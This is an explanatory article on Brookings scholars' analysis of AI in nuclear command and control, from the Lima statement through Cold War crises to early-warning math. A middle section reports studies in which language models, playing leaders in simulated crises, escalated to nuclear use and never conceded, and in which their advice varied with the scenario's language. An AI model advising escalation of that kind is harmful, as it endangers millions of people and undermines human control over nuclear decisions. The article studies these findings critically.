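# Brookings scholars on artificial intelligence and nuclear command and control

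## The Brookings center, nuclear command and control, and the 2024 Biden–Xi statement

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, consists of the people, procedures, sensors and links a state uses to detect an attack, decide on nuclear use and send orders to its forces. As armed forces use artificial intelligence for more of their work, scholars have begun to ask what it could do in and around these systems, including a few at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. Brookings has held unofficial talks on AI and security with Tsinghua University in Beijing since October 2019, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), from the university's Center for International Security and Strategy. In 2024, five years after the talks began, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on a one-sentence statement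 about human control of nuclear weapons.

### The center and its authors

The Strobe Talbott Center for Security, Strategy, and Technology is part of Brookings' Foreign Policy program and is named after a former Brookings president. According to Brookings' *About the Center for Security, Strategy, and Technology*, its work ranges from grand strategy and defense budgets to terrorist networks, and nuclear doctrine and arms control are only one part of it.

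Michael O'Hanlon, whom Brookings lists as the center's director, wrote the one commentary devoted to the subject, *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*. Melanie Sisson, a senior fellow, studies deterrence and the military uses of new technology, and her Brookings page lists US nuclear strategy as her current work. Caitlin Talmadge, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, holds a nonresident post at Brookings, which describes her next book, with Brendan Rittenhouse Green, as a study of nuclear escalation. Colin Kahl, also nonresident, directs an institute at Stanford and was the Pentagon's under secretary for policy from April 2021 to July 2023, according to his Brookings page. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), not Brookings, published his main report on AI and nuclear weapons, *Averting AI Armageddon*, in 2025.

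Other Brookings scholars outside the Talbott Center also touch on the subject. Ryan Hass directs the John L. Thornton China Center, where R. David Edelman, who leads a technology and security project at MIT, is a nonresident senior fellow. The podcast transcript *From Geneva* (2026) lists both with these titles. Mark MacCarthy is in the Center for Technology Innovation, part of the Governance Studies program, according to his Brookings page.

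This very small body of work consists of O'Hanlon's commentary, one joint US–Chinese paper, a handful of related pieces, and a webinar, *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations between the United States and China?*, which Kahl opened on January 10, 2025. Brookings takes no institutional position, and a notice under O'Hanlon's commentary attributes each publication to its author alone.

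### One warning, from sensor to launch order

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), John Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who once ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, distinguishes two terms that people often confuse. Nuclear command and control (NC2) is the president's exercise of authority over nuclear operations, and nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3) is the means of exercising it. By his count, the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems. American doctrine divides the work into five functions: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, deciding, and directing the forces after a decision.

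Early warning systems use satellites, radars and analysts to detect and assess a possible attack. A satellite might, for example, register the heat of what look like missiles leaving their silos. Chatham House, a London think tank, argues in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) that an AI model could recognize patterns in such data faster than a person can and so give leaders more time. The same model could also report an attack when there is none.

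Analysts must then judge whether the warning is true, including whether radar data confirm the satellite's detection and whether an attack fits the other side's behavior over the past week. AI could help answer these questions by combining imagery, intercepts and intelligence reports. Shanahan worries that errors can spread when one model's mistake becomes an input to the next. He also worries about automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, which he expects to be worst under the time pressure and confusion of a crisis. An adversary could deliberately make matters worse, for instance with forged audio of a political leader.

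If the warning stands, senior officers brief the leader and present options. AI could help draft those options or estimate their consequences. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in the assessments behind the options, because a judgment that began as a chatbot's summary can reach the briefing with no indication of its origin.

So far, AI has only advised. In the United States, the president decides whether to launch nuclear weapons. An AI system would be making that decision if it could order a launch, or if its output started a launch that went ahead unless somebody stopped it. Specialists call the second arrangement having a human "on the loop." *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, from the Arms Control Association, a Washington advocacy group, contrasts this with having a human "in the loop," whose approval the system needs before it acts.

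The last step is sending the order to the forces. Officers authenticate it and pass it to the crews of missiles, submarines and bombers. AI could harmlessly advise on which path through damaged communications still works. It could also take over checks that people now make before they act, and a fault might then cause the forces to carry out an order that no leader gave.

Advice differs from a decision because a person can refuse it, but refusing takes time and some independent view of the facts. Shanahan notes that a launch on warning may leave only minutes, and that leaders may not know AI has shaped the information in front of them. A president who approves the only option on the screen, based on an assessment nobody can check in time, has formally made the decision but may have had little control over it.

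Much of this is still prospective. In September 2025, Shanahan wrote that he saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures, though he thought its spread into neighboring systems was all but certain. He also quotes General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, who told the Senate in March 2025 that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making," subordinate to human authority. The two statements are consistent only if "directly" is read fairly narrowly.

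The danger of a doubtful warning depends on what a leader stands to lose by waiting. A state has a second-strike capability if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Sisson (2021) writes in *Anticipating the Effects of Emerging Technologies on Nuclear Deterrence* that deterrence rests on mutual confidence in that ability. An attacker that expects retaliation whatever it does gains little by striking first, and a defender that trusts its forces to survive can wait to find out whether an alarm is real. Strategic stability is the condition in which no nuclear-armed state has a strong reason to strike first, even in a crisis.

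In the *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, its public statement of nuclear policy, the Department of Defense wrote that it keeps the ability to launch while under attack but does not rely on it, because US forces can withstand a first strike. A government that fears losing its missiles in the first half hour has more reason to automate, and *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, in the *Texas National Security Review*, links higher confidence in second-strike forces to a lower likelihood that states will take dangerous risks with AI in the nuclear domain.

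### What Biden and Xi agreed in Lima

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, on November 16, 2024, on the sidelines of an Asia-Pacific summit. According to the White House (2024) readout, they affirmed a need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." The nuclear commitment is limited to that statement, which does not mention AI, although the sentences before and after it do. In the sentence that follows, the leaders stressed only the need to weigh the risks of military AI and develop it in a "prudent and responsible manner."

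The United States had already committed to the principle in August 2022, when it joined Britain and France in telling a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that they would keep human control and involvement for all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The Nuclear Posture Review repeated the commitment that October, with a human "in the loop" for decisions to start and to end nuclear use. Kahl was running the Pentagon's policy office at the time.

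Three weeks before Lima, on October 24, 2024, Biden issued a national security memorandum on AI. A companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), prohibited agencies from using AI to remove the human from those same steps of informing and executing nuclear decisions. Xiaodon Liang reported in *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (2024) that agencies could seek waivers from some of the framework's other requirements but not from its prohibitions.

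China's participation made the statement news. Asma Khalid, covering the summit for American public radio, reported in *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI and nuclear decisions* (2024) that Beijing had never made such a statement before. Liang, citing Bloomberg, wrote that the two leaders had "renewed" a commitment, but that does not match the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that day that it was the first such statement by the two countries and that they had not had this agreement at their previous summit, in Woodside, California, a year earlier.

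A reporter at the same briefing pointed out that China had recently declined to sign a text on military AI at a conference in Seoul. That text, quoted by the Arms Control Association, used the broad American formula about informing and executing decisions, while the Lima sentence mentions only the decision. The narrower wording may have made agreement possible, but this is a guess, since Sullivan would not explain the change in China's position.

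Sullivan saw the sentence as a basic principle from which the two countries could build toward other work on avoiding mistakes and miscalculation. He described a long-term danger that two nuclear powers with advanced AI would fail to reach "a meeting of the minds on basically anything in those spaces." He did not claim that anyone had been about to give a machine control of nuclear weapons. He had no assurance that the incoming Trump administration would continue the effort.

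In *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), Peter W. Singer, who writes on military technology, treats the promise as an easy one, since leaders would never have given the decision away. Sullivan grants in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that it may look easy, but writes that it took more than a year to negotiate. Chinese officials tend to distrust American proposals for reducing risk, and Russia had opposed similar language elsewhere, so Beijing's agreement set it somewhat apart from Moscow. Singer and Sullivan are probably both right, in that the promise was hard to secure but did little to restrain anyone.

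Both governments have since returned to the principle. In a November 2025 white paper, China wrote that humans must bear ultimate responsibility and keep the relevant weapons systems under their control. In May 2026, the Trump administration restated the American commitment, including the part about informing the president's decisions. The Arms Control Association quotes both texts.

### What the sentence leaves open

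The Lima sentence covers only one step in the response to a warning. A state could let AI detect an attack, judge it genuine, choose the targets and rank the options, and still comply so long as a person made the final choice. It could arguably automate much of what follows the choice as well. The American formula also covers steps before and after the choice, but its scope is still open to dispute because the Nuclear Posture Review doesn't list which actions are "critical" to informing a president.

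The two leaders also did not define "human control." The Pentagon's 2012 definition of a human in the loop, which the Arms Control Association cites, requires an operator to select and authorize specific targets. That definition suits a missile battery, but it is much less clear how it would apply to an intelligence estimate that forty people and several models contributed to. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, found in *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025) that states still had no shared understanding of "human control," "meaningful human control" or the two kinds of loop. Russia objects to including "meaningful human control" in international agreements, arguing that the phrase has no clear legal definition.

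Checking compliance would be harder still, and the readout contains no provision for it. Inspectors can count missiles, but counting algorithms is, as Sullivan observes, "quite another" thing, and finding out everything a given algorithm can do is even harder. Herbert Lin, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), expects the task to be daunting even with intrusive inspections, which no nuclear power has offered for its command systems. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command, Control, and Communications Systems*, adds that states may have no way to verify human control over each other's weapons. Each government must therefore rely on the other's word, which offers some reassurance in peacetime but probably less in a crisis, when one side may suspect the other of having automated after all.

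People who support the statement tend to remember it as stronger than it was. O'Hanlon opens his commentary by reporting that Xi and Biden agreed AI "should never be empowered to decide to launch a nuclear war." This turns the need the leaders affirmed into a permanent ban, and it mentions AI, which the original sentence does not. His version is weaker in other ways. "Launch a nuclear war" could be read to exclude retaliation, whereas the leaders' phrase, the decision to use nuclear weapons, covers any use. A ban on letting a machine decide is also satisfied if any person signs off, while "human control," if anyone defined it, might require that the person have the time and information to refuse.

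O'Hanlon argues that the rule should also bar AI systems from ordering conventional attacks on another country's nuclear missiles, which the Lima wording does not cover. An AI system that ordered such an attack would not be deciding to use nuclear weapons, but it could easily bring about their use. He bases the argument on the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when most of President Kennedy's advisers recommended a conventional air attack.

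## Historical evidence: three Cold War crises and the case against letting AI decide

O'Hanlon published his Brookings commentary on February 28, 2025, a little over three months after the Lima summit. In it he imagines that AI had existed during the Cold War, and that a superpower had trusted it to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons or to pre-empt an attack it expected. He works through three crises, one from 1962 and two from 1983. His argument comes to this:

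1. In each crisis, military doctrine or most expert opinion favored a strike, or at least a nuclear alert.
2. An AI trained on that doctrine and opinion might well have recommended the same.
3. Acting on the recommendation could have led to nuclear war.
4. A person who departed from the conventional wisdom kept that from happening.

He concludes that no AI should have the power to start a nuclear war, whether by launching nuclear weapons or by ordering a conventional strike on another country's nuclear weapons.

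O'Hanlon calls it imprudent to assume that people will always show restraint, and he grants that a very good AI might have counseled restraint in these same crises, perhaps better than some humans would have. He accepts that AI can serve as a check on human thinking. His conclusion is therefore a precaution against one catastrophic mistake, and it could hold even if AI gave better advice than people in most crises.

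### Cuba, October 1962

In 1962, the Soviet Union shipped nuclear-capable missiles and tactical nuclear weapons to Cuba. American intelligence discovered the shipments but did not know how many warheads had already arrived. By O'Hanlon's account, almost all of Kennedy's advisers, including the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended conventional air strikes. Soviet submarine commanders, who had nuclear-tipped torpedoes, might have responded to strikes by attacking American warships, and Soviet troops on the island might have attacked the US base at Guantánamo Bay. Kennedy instead chose a naval quarantine and quiet diplomacy, offering to remove American missiles from Turkey and never to invade Cuba.

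O'Hanlon thinks an AI would have made the same recommendation as the advisers. American officials regarded the Western Hemisphere as closed to hostile powers, and no sensor could rule out the presence of warheads. Under the doctrine of the time, the "cautious" choice for an AI would therefore have been to destroy the missiles before they became operational. He attributes Kennedy's different view to the president's combat experience in the Second World War and to the failed Bay of Pigs invasion a year earlier.

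O'Hanlon doesn't say at what point in the crisis his "almost all" applied. The timing matters because Singer writes that many of the most dangerous American options came up in the frantic early days and that officials later dropped them. If air strikes were among those options, days of argument contributed to the restraint, along with the president's temperament. Officials would then have had time to overrule an AI adviser that argued for a strike, whereas an AI with authority to order one could have ended the debate on the first day.

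O'Hanlon also draws on the Cuban crisis to propose extending the ban to conventional strikes on "nuclear-capable" weapons. But this category is broad. Many aircraft and missiles can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, and an attacker may not know which kind is aboard. O'Hanlon does not explain how an AI system in a conventional war would recognize the targets it had to leave to people.

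### Petrov's false alarm, September 1983

Stanislav Petrov was the watch officer when a Soviet warning system reported five American intercontinental missiles, perhaps 20 minutes from detonation. According to O'Hanlon, prevailing doctrine held that any incoming attack probably required immediate retaliation, but Petrov reported a false alarm. The sensors had picked up sunlight reflecting off unusual clouds.

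Petrov reasoned that a real American attack would be much larger, since five missiles could do little damage to Soviet nuclear forces and would only provoke retaliation. The World Economic Forum's *How AI could increase the risk of nuclear war* (2018) adds that technicians were telling him over an intercom that they could not find the missiles on their radar screens or telescopes, which gave him another reason for doubt.

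O'Hanlon credits Petrov's instinct and "basic human essence." But a programmer could write both of Petrov's reasons into software, as rules to check whether a second sensor confirms the attack and whether the attack is large enough to make sense. An error that its designers did not foresee is a harder problem for a machine, and this alarm began with one. O'Hanlon first calls what an AI would have done "anyone's guess," then writes that an AI-directed center, or a different officer, would likely have taken the five missiles for an attempt to kill the Soviet leadership or made some other mistake. If a different officer would have failed too, the Soviet Union was lucky in who was on duty that night, and the case is weak evidence for trusting human judgment in general.

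Petrov also had less authority than the legend suggests. O'Hanlon writes that he decided not to recommend retaliation, and the World Economic Forum's account has him on the telephone to a duty officer. Neither describes him as able to launch anything. His superiors would have had to believe a mistaken report and act on it within minutes. They might have done so, but O'Hanlon goes from a wrong assessment to a Soviet strike without considering their role.

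### Able Archer, November 1983

NATO held Able Archer 83, a rehearsal of its procedures for nuclear release, from November 7 to 11. (O'Hanlon's introduction puts it in October, but he later gives the right month.) U.S.-Soviet relations were already bad. Soviet pilots had shot down a Korean airliner in September, and the United States was about to station Pershing II missiles in Europe, where they would have a short flight time to Moscow.

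According to O'Hanlon, NATO crews placed dummy warheads on aircraft, Soviet intelligence could not tell that they were fake, and Soviet commanders readied real ones. Leonard Perroots, the American general in charge of intelligence for US Air Forces in Europe, advised against responding in kind. O'Hanlon expects that an AI trained on standard procedures would have recommended at least a nuclear alert. American officials knew their exercise was harmless and assumed that the Soviets knew it too, so real Soviet warheads would have looked like preparation for an attack.

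Historians dispute how dangerous this was. *The War Scare That Wasn't*, a 2020 article by Simon Miles, makes the skeptical case using archives from across the former Warsaw Pact. Miles traces most of the alarming story to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain. None of the documents Gordievsky smuggled out connects the exercise to Project RYaN, the Soviet effort to detect a surprise attack. Miles found that RYaN was little more than a research project at the time. Former Soviet officials wrote about the airliner as the great danger of that year and left Able Archer out of their memoirs. But the KGB's archives remain closed, and Miles concedes that the records of its allies are an imperfect substitute.

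The evidence for real danger comes mainly from American and British intelligence. The National Security Archive's *Able Archer War Scare "Potentially Disastrous"* (2021) presents a memorandum that Perroots wrote on retiring in 1989. According to the Archive's summary, intercepts showed that an alert in the Soviet 4th Air Army "included preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons." Slate's *Apocalypse Averted* (2021) reported that crews loaded nuclear bombs onto several planes. For one squadron, at Neuruppin in East Germany, American analysts inferred this from its request to fly without a jamming pod because of an unexpected weight problem. According to a press report held by the Archive, they concluded that the squadron must be carrying a "warload" it had never carried before. Miles (2021) argues in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* that such incomplete information does not prove the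 aircraft were ready for nuclear war.

The dummy warheads are also doubtful. A reply to the researcher Nate Jones, in a 2017 exchange of letters reproduced on the blog Unredacted, points out that a presidential advisory board had only been told about them, with no dates to place them in the exercise. In its 1990 report, the main official source for the alarming view, the board wrote only that Soviet military leaders "may have been seriously concerned." A 1984 American intelligence estimate had concluded that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent conflict.

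An air force can go on alert without its government expecting war, so the intercepts and Miles's archives could both be right. In that case the Soviet Union was further from striking than O'Hanlon implies, but an American alert might still have made the situation worse, a possibility Perroots raised in 1989. When his commander asked at the time of the crisis whether to load up in response, Perroots advised watching the situation because there was "insufficient evidence to justify increasing our real alert posture," as Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *That Time an Airman Accidentally Prevented a Nuclear Apocalypse* quotes him. That reasoning was fairly ordinary, and a well-designed AI could conceivably give the same advice.

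### What three good outcomes can prove

O'Hanlon chose crises in which somebody showed restraint and no war followed, so they cannot be used to estimate how often human judgment fails. Even if people failed in half of all such crises, three picked at random would all end well one time in eight, and O'Hanlon did not pick his at random. Kenneth Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, calls the wider problem survivorship bias: the only great-power nuclear crises available for study are those that ended without nuclear use.

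The cases also provide no AI failure rate to compare with the human one, since no AI took part. Miles notes that, with so few crises on record, a revised account of just one changes the overall evidence considerably. The cases can show that doctrine may be badly wrong in a crisis, and that it helps to have someone with the standing to ignore it. They justify caution, but they cannot show that people are safer than machines.

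### Language models in simulated crises

Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, also came fairly close to running O'Hanlon's thought experiment. He had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played itself once. The fictional states resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. A young, Harvard-educated president, humbled by early foreign-policy setbacks, faces an unpredictable party leader whose country has a larger army but fewer warheads.

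On every turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They moved simultaneously, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. The side that acted more forcefully generally gained territory, and a side won if its lead grew large enough. Nine games could last up to 40 turns, and the other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

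At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meaning limited strikes on military targets, in 20 of the 21 games (95%). The exception was a 40-turn game that GPT-5.2 played against itself. The headline of King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), gives the same percentage but refers to nuclear threats, which both sides made in 95% of games. No model chose any of the eight options for concession or withdrawal. Deadlines made GPT-5.2 much more likely to use nuclear weapons, which it did in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline.

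All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two cases resulted from a rule that simulated accidents. Whenever a model took a nuclear-level action, even a threat, there was a 5 to 15% chance that the game would replace it with something one to three steps more severe. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that these accidents always made matters worse. They happened 46 times, and Payne's totals count the results as though the models had chosen them. It also points out that even the most aggressive model used nuclear weapons in at most 11% of its actions, a much less alarming figure than 95% of games.

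The scenarios also pushed the models toward escalation. One included the statement that "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate," and made decisive nuclear action a requirement for success. No people played under the same rules, so the results cannot show that humans would have done better. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in all his findings and that newer models may behave differently.

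A larger test produced a far lower rate of nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 written scenarios. It varied the country and the wording and asked every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time, but chose nuclear threats 8 to 22% of the time, depending on the model.

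This study asked each question separately, with no opponent to respond, so it did not replicate Payne's. The two results are also less contradictory than they look. An average game in Payne's tournament contained about 31 decisions. If a model chose nuclear use in 2% of its decisions, independently each time, nearly half of games that long would include nuclear use. The remaining gap presumably reflects the pressure of an opponent, the scoring and the deadlines. Both studies tested GPT-5.2, and its behavior depended heavily on the setting.

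The models' inconsistency may be a better argument against delegation than their aggression. Jensen and colleagues found that all five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and that on 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, though the researchers caution that some of this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the same history of a crisis in different languages. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, some recommended a nuclear strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English. A government could not sensibly give authority to a system whose advice on nuclear war depends on the language of the question.

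These experiments lend some support to O'Hanlon's second premise. Payne suggests that the models may have absorbed Cold War writing that treats tactical nuclear weapons as usable, which is close to what O'Hanlon feared from training on doctrine. But modern models are also trained on histories of the Cuban crisis and of Petrov, and they rarely chose nuclear use when asked single questions, which suggests that doctrine is not their only influence. Neither study compared the models with humans. Jensen and colleagues review an earlier US–China wargame that did, in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts, but that game had no nuclear options.

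### Singer's objection

Singer thinks this attention is misplaced. He argues that leaders, especially autocrats, would never give away the nuclear decision. He also argues in his June 2026 essay that armed forces have little use for AI in making it. They want AI for finding moving targets quickly, whereas nuclear plans mostly concern large targets chosen in advance. He cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which involved nuclear decisions.

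Singer would rather governments worried about three ways AI could lead people to start a nuclear war. An AI arms race makes governments feel less secure, because they believe whoever leads in AI will take everything. Deepfakes, faulty systems and overconfidence make misjudgment more likely. AI also helps guide maneuvering hypersonic weapons, which leave leaders less time to respond, and Singer would make those weapons the first priority for arms control.

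Payne partly agrees. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," he told Axios in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), but he added that strategists already use such systems for advice. Singer replies that leaders would not blindly follow a machine against their own judgment. That is probably true of a president who knows the advice comes from a machine, but it is less reassuring if AI has shaped the intelligence behind the advice, as Shanahan fears. Two of O'Hanlon's three crises illustrate the dangers Singer describes at least as well as those O'Hanlon describes. Petrov's alarm was a machine error that reached him as a warning, and Able Archer was a misperception, if the alarming reading of it is right.

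O'Hanlon's proposal on conventional strikes holds up best against the objection. Singer's reasons for expecting restraint apply to nuclear launch, but he describes the opposite pressure in conventional war. In the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, American forces struck more than 10,000 targets, using AI to track potential targets and sort them for attack. In a war at that pace against a nuclear-armed state, missiles that carry nuclear warheads could end up on the same target lists, and people would have far less time to notice than Kennedy had.

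## Theoretical analysis: early warning, decision time, second-strike forces and escalation

The dangers that worry Singer would remain even if people kept the decision to use nuclear weapons. People could still receive false warnings from AI, have less time to think because of it, lose confidence in their retaliatory forces, or see a conventional war turn nuclear. Brookings scholars have written mostly about the last two. The political scientist Michael Horowitz sets out the arguments on both sides in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. He concludes that nobody yet has the evidence to choose between them, because armed forces have barely begun to bring AI into nuclear systems. For now, the debate relies on arguments from physics, psychology and Cold War history.

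### Early warning

A highly accurate warning system can still be wrong nearly every time it sounds an alarm, because nuclear attacks are so rare. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million. A sensor detects 99% of real attacks and has a one in 10,000 chance of raising a false alarm on a day without one. Over a million days, or about 2,700 years, there would be roughly one attack, which the sensor would almost certainly detect, and 100 false alarms. Only about 1% of alarms would therefore be real.

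If a second sensor had the same error rates but failed independently of the first, both would raise a false alarm on the same day only once in 100 million days, so a warning from both would be about 99% likely to be real. The 1983 radar search gave Petrov this kind of check.

| Illustrative case | Chance of attack that day | Chance of a false alarm | Chance the alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor, quiet times | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
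| Two independent sensors, quiet times | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000,000 | 99% |
| Two sensors that share 1% of their false alarms, quiet times | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 1,000,000 | 49% |
| One sensor, crisis | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 91% |
| One sensor, crisis with more false alarms | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 50% |

The 99% figure depends heavily on the two sensors' false alarms being independent. If just one in a hundred of the first sensor's false alarms has a cause that also sets off the second, the figure falls to about 49%. AI could easily introduce such causes. Horowitz points out that developers would have to train a launch-detection model on simulated attacks because there are so few real ones. Two models trained on the same simulations may fail in the same way, even if one analyzes satellite images and the other radar returns. An adversary who learned to fool one might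 fool both.

An attack is more likely in a crisis, so an alarm is more credible even if the sensors are no more accurate. If the chance of an attack that day is one in 1,000, an alarm from a single sensor is about 91% likely to be real, and a leader would have good reason to take it seriously. But leaders have to estimate that chance by judging the adversary's intentions, because no instrument measures it. If the true figure is one in 100,000, a leader who believes it is one in 1,000 will think the alarm is 91% likely to be real when it is only 9% likely. Crises also bring more exercises, missile movements and jamming, and if these made false alarms ten times as common, the 91% would fall to about 50%. If AI has shaped the intelligence behind the leader's judgment, as Shanahan fears, the alarm and the reason for believing it might come from the same faulty model.

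AI could also help, mainly by reducing false alarms. Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% would barely change the original 1% chance that an alarm is real, while cutting false alarms tenfold would raise that chance to 9%. An independent second check would help far more. Proving any of this in advance would be hard, because one false alarm in 10,000 days is one in about 27 years, and no new model has a record that long.

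Brookings authors have written little about these error rates. O'Hanlon treats Petrov's alarm as a test of one man's judgment and says little about the sensors. Brookings published Bruce Blair's *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War* in 1993, long before today's AI. Horowitz cites it on how both superpowers automated the transmission of launch orders.

### Decision time and automation bias

Most land-based missiles would take a little under 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China, according to Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, in a podcast interview with the nonprofit 80,000 Hours. A leader must decide how to respond in the time left after detection, assessment and briefing. If AI shortened those steps, the leader would have longer to think. Horowitz connects this to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between quick, intuitive judgment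 and slower deliberation. A few extra minutes could allow more deliberation and make a hasty response to a false warning less likely.

In a wider war, speed could have the opposite effect. Armed forces want AI partly to act before an opponent does. A government that fears losing a war within hours may adopt a policy of launching on warning, or give commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons. Horowitz also says governments might hold back because leaders dislike losing control over escalation and nuclear war plans already account for rapid conventional defeat. Much probably depends on how the time that AI saves is used. Procedures could reserve it for checking the warning, but staff who can produce options in two minutes may come to expect a decision just as quickly.

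Extra time helps only if people use it to question the machine, and automation bias makes that less likely. Horowitz cites experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people with no aid. They missed events the aid had not flagged and followed its wrong advice when other, entirely accurate instruments contradicted it. In 2003, US Patriot missile crews trusted a system that misidentified friendly aircraft, with fatal results.

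Early warning seems likely to produce this bias. An officer using the invented sensor above could serve a whole career without seeing a false alarm, and so would have good reason to trust the system if one came. An officer who knows that the sensor detects 99% of attacks may also assume that an alarm is 99% likely to be real, when in quiet times the probability is about 1%.

Horowitz expects automation bias to be worst early in a technology's life, when expectations exceed performance. Accidents and disappointments may then create a "trust gap," in which people underrate a system that has improved, until experience brings expectations into line with performance. The gap is also dangerous because officers might ignore a good model that has correctly identified an alarm as false, though he thinks a little excess doubt could be useful in missile warning. He notes that this sequence is a conceptual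 model that not every technology follows. Training may matter more than the technology's age, since he and Lauren Kahn found that people with little knowledge or experience of AI tended to be overconfident in it.

Brookings authors have written little about decision time either. Sisson came close in 2021, when she questioned the fear of hypersonic missiles that Singer shares. She found no technical consensus that these missiles shorten warning as American officials feared. She also argued that they would not threaten the US ability to retaliate, which bombers and submarines would still protect. *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a joint US–Chinese paper that Brookings published, bears on automation bias. In it, Sun Chenghao, a Chinese participant in the dialogue with Tsinghua, writes that many systems with a human nominally in or on the loop reduce that person's role to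 formal approval.

### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

A second-strike capability lets a leader wait out a doubtful alarm. Lalwani describes three ways to undermine an adversary's capability: destroying the whole arsenal in one attack, disabling the command networks, or building missile defenses that could stop whatever survived. The debate about AI is mostly about the first way and the weapons that survive by hiding, which are missile submarines and the missiles that Russia and China carry on large trucks.

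Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, who was interviewed with Lalwani, explains how AI might find a submarine. A model could combine faint signals from many sensors, including sonar, detectors that register how a steel hull disturbs the magnetic field, and satellite radar that might pick up a wake. Uncrewed underwater vehicles could then help track the submarine. On land, a model trained on pictures of the missile launchers that China parades through Beijing could search satellite images much faster than analysts can. An attacker who trusted such a system might think a disarming first strike was possible. The other side might then feel pressure to fire first, even if the system didn't work.

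Brookings scholars differ on how likely this is at sea. Sisson wrote in 2021 that the oceans would eventually become "more rather than less scrutable," though they would stay hard to search for longer than anywhere else. *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) goes further, arguing that widespread sensors and data analysis are already making retaliatory forces vulnerable, perhaps including submarines. Tom Stefanick, a nonresident fellow at the Talbott Center, expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years (*Undersea nuclear forces*, 2025). At a forum held by the center's scholars in February 2026, his colleague Bruce Jones called the AI industry's talk of transparent oceans "a complete nonsense" (Brookings transcript, *US Policy in a Changing Nuclear Landscape*, 2026).

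Physical limits on detection support Stefanick and Jones's view. Seawater blocks radar, so searchers rely mainly on sound, and modern submarines are so quiet that they occasionally collide with each other. Better algorithms cannot recover a signal buried in noise. Stefanick adds that any detector must trade missed submarines against false alarms. Early-warning systems face the same tradeoff. Across tens of millions of square kilometers of ocean, even a low false-alarm rate would send hunters after many false targets. There are also fewer submarines to do the hunting, since the US Navy's nuclear attack fleet fell from 96 in 1985 to 50 in 2022.

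The defender can add to the confusion with jamming, or with decoys that play recordings of a submarine. Russia and China also keep their missile submarines in bastions, which are protected waters near home. Sensors and underwater drones are much easier to install and maintain there than off a distant enemy's coast, so Stefanick expects new technology to protect submarines more than it threatens them.

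O'Hanlon (2018), in *Forecasting Change in Military Technology, 2020-2040*, asked for concrete analysis instead of exuberance about futuristic weapons. Sanchez's *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* provides such an analysis for submarines, covering quantum sensors, AI, satellites and advanced acoustics. He found that only AI-enhanced passive sonar, which listens without emitting sound, offers a real improvement in detection, and that the improvement is incremental.

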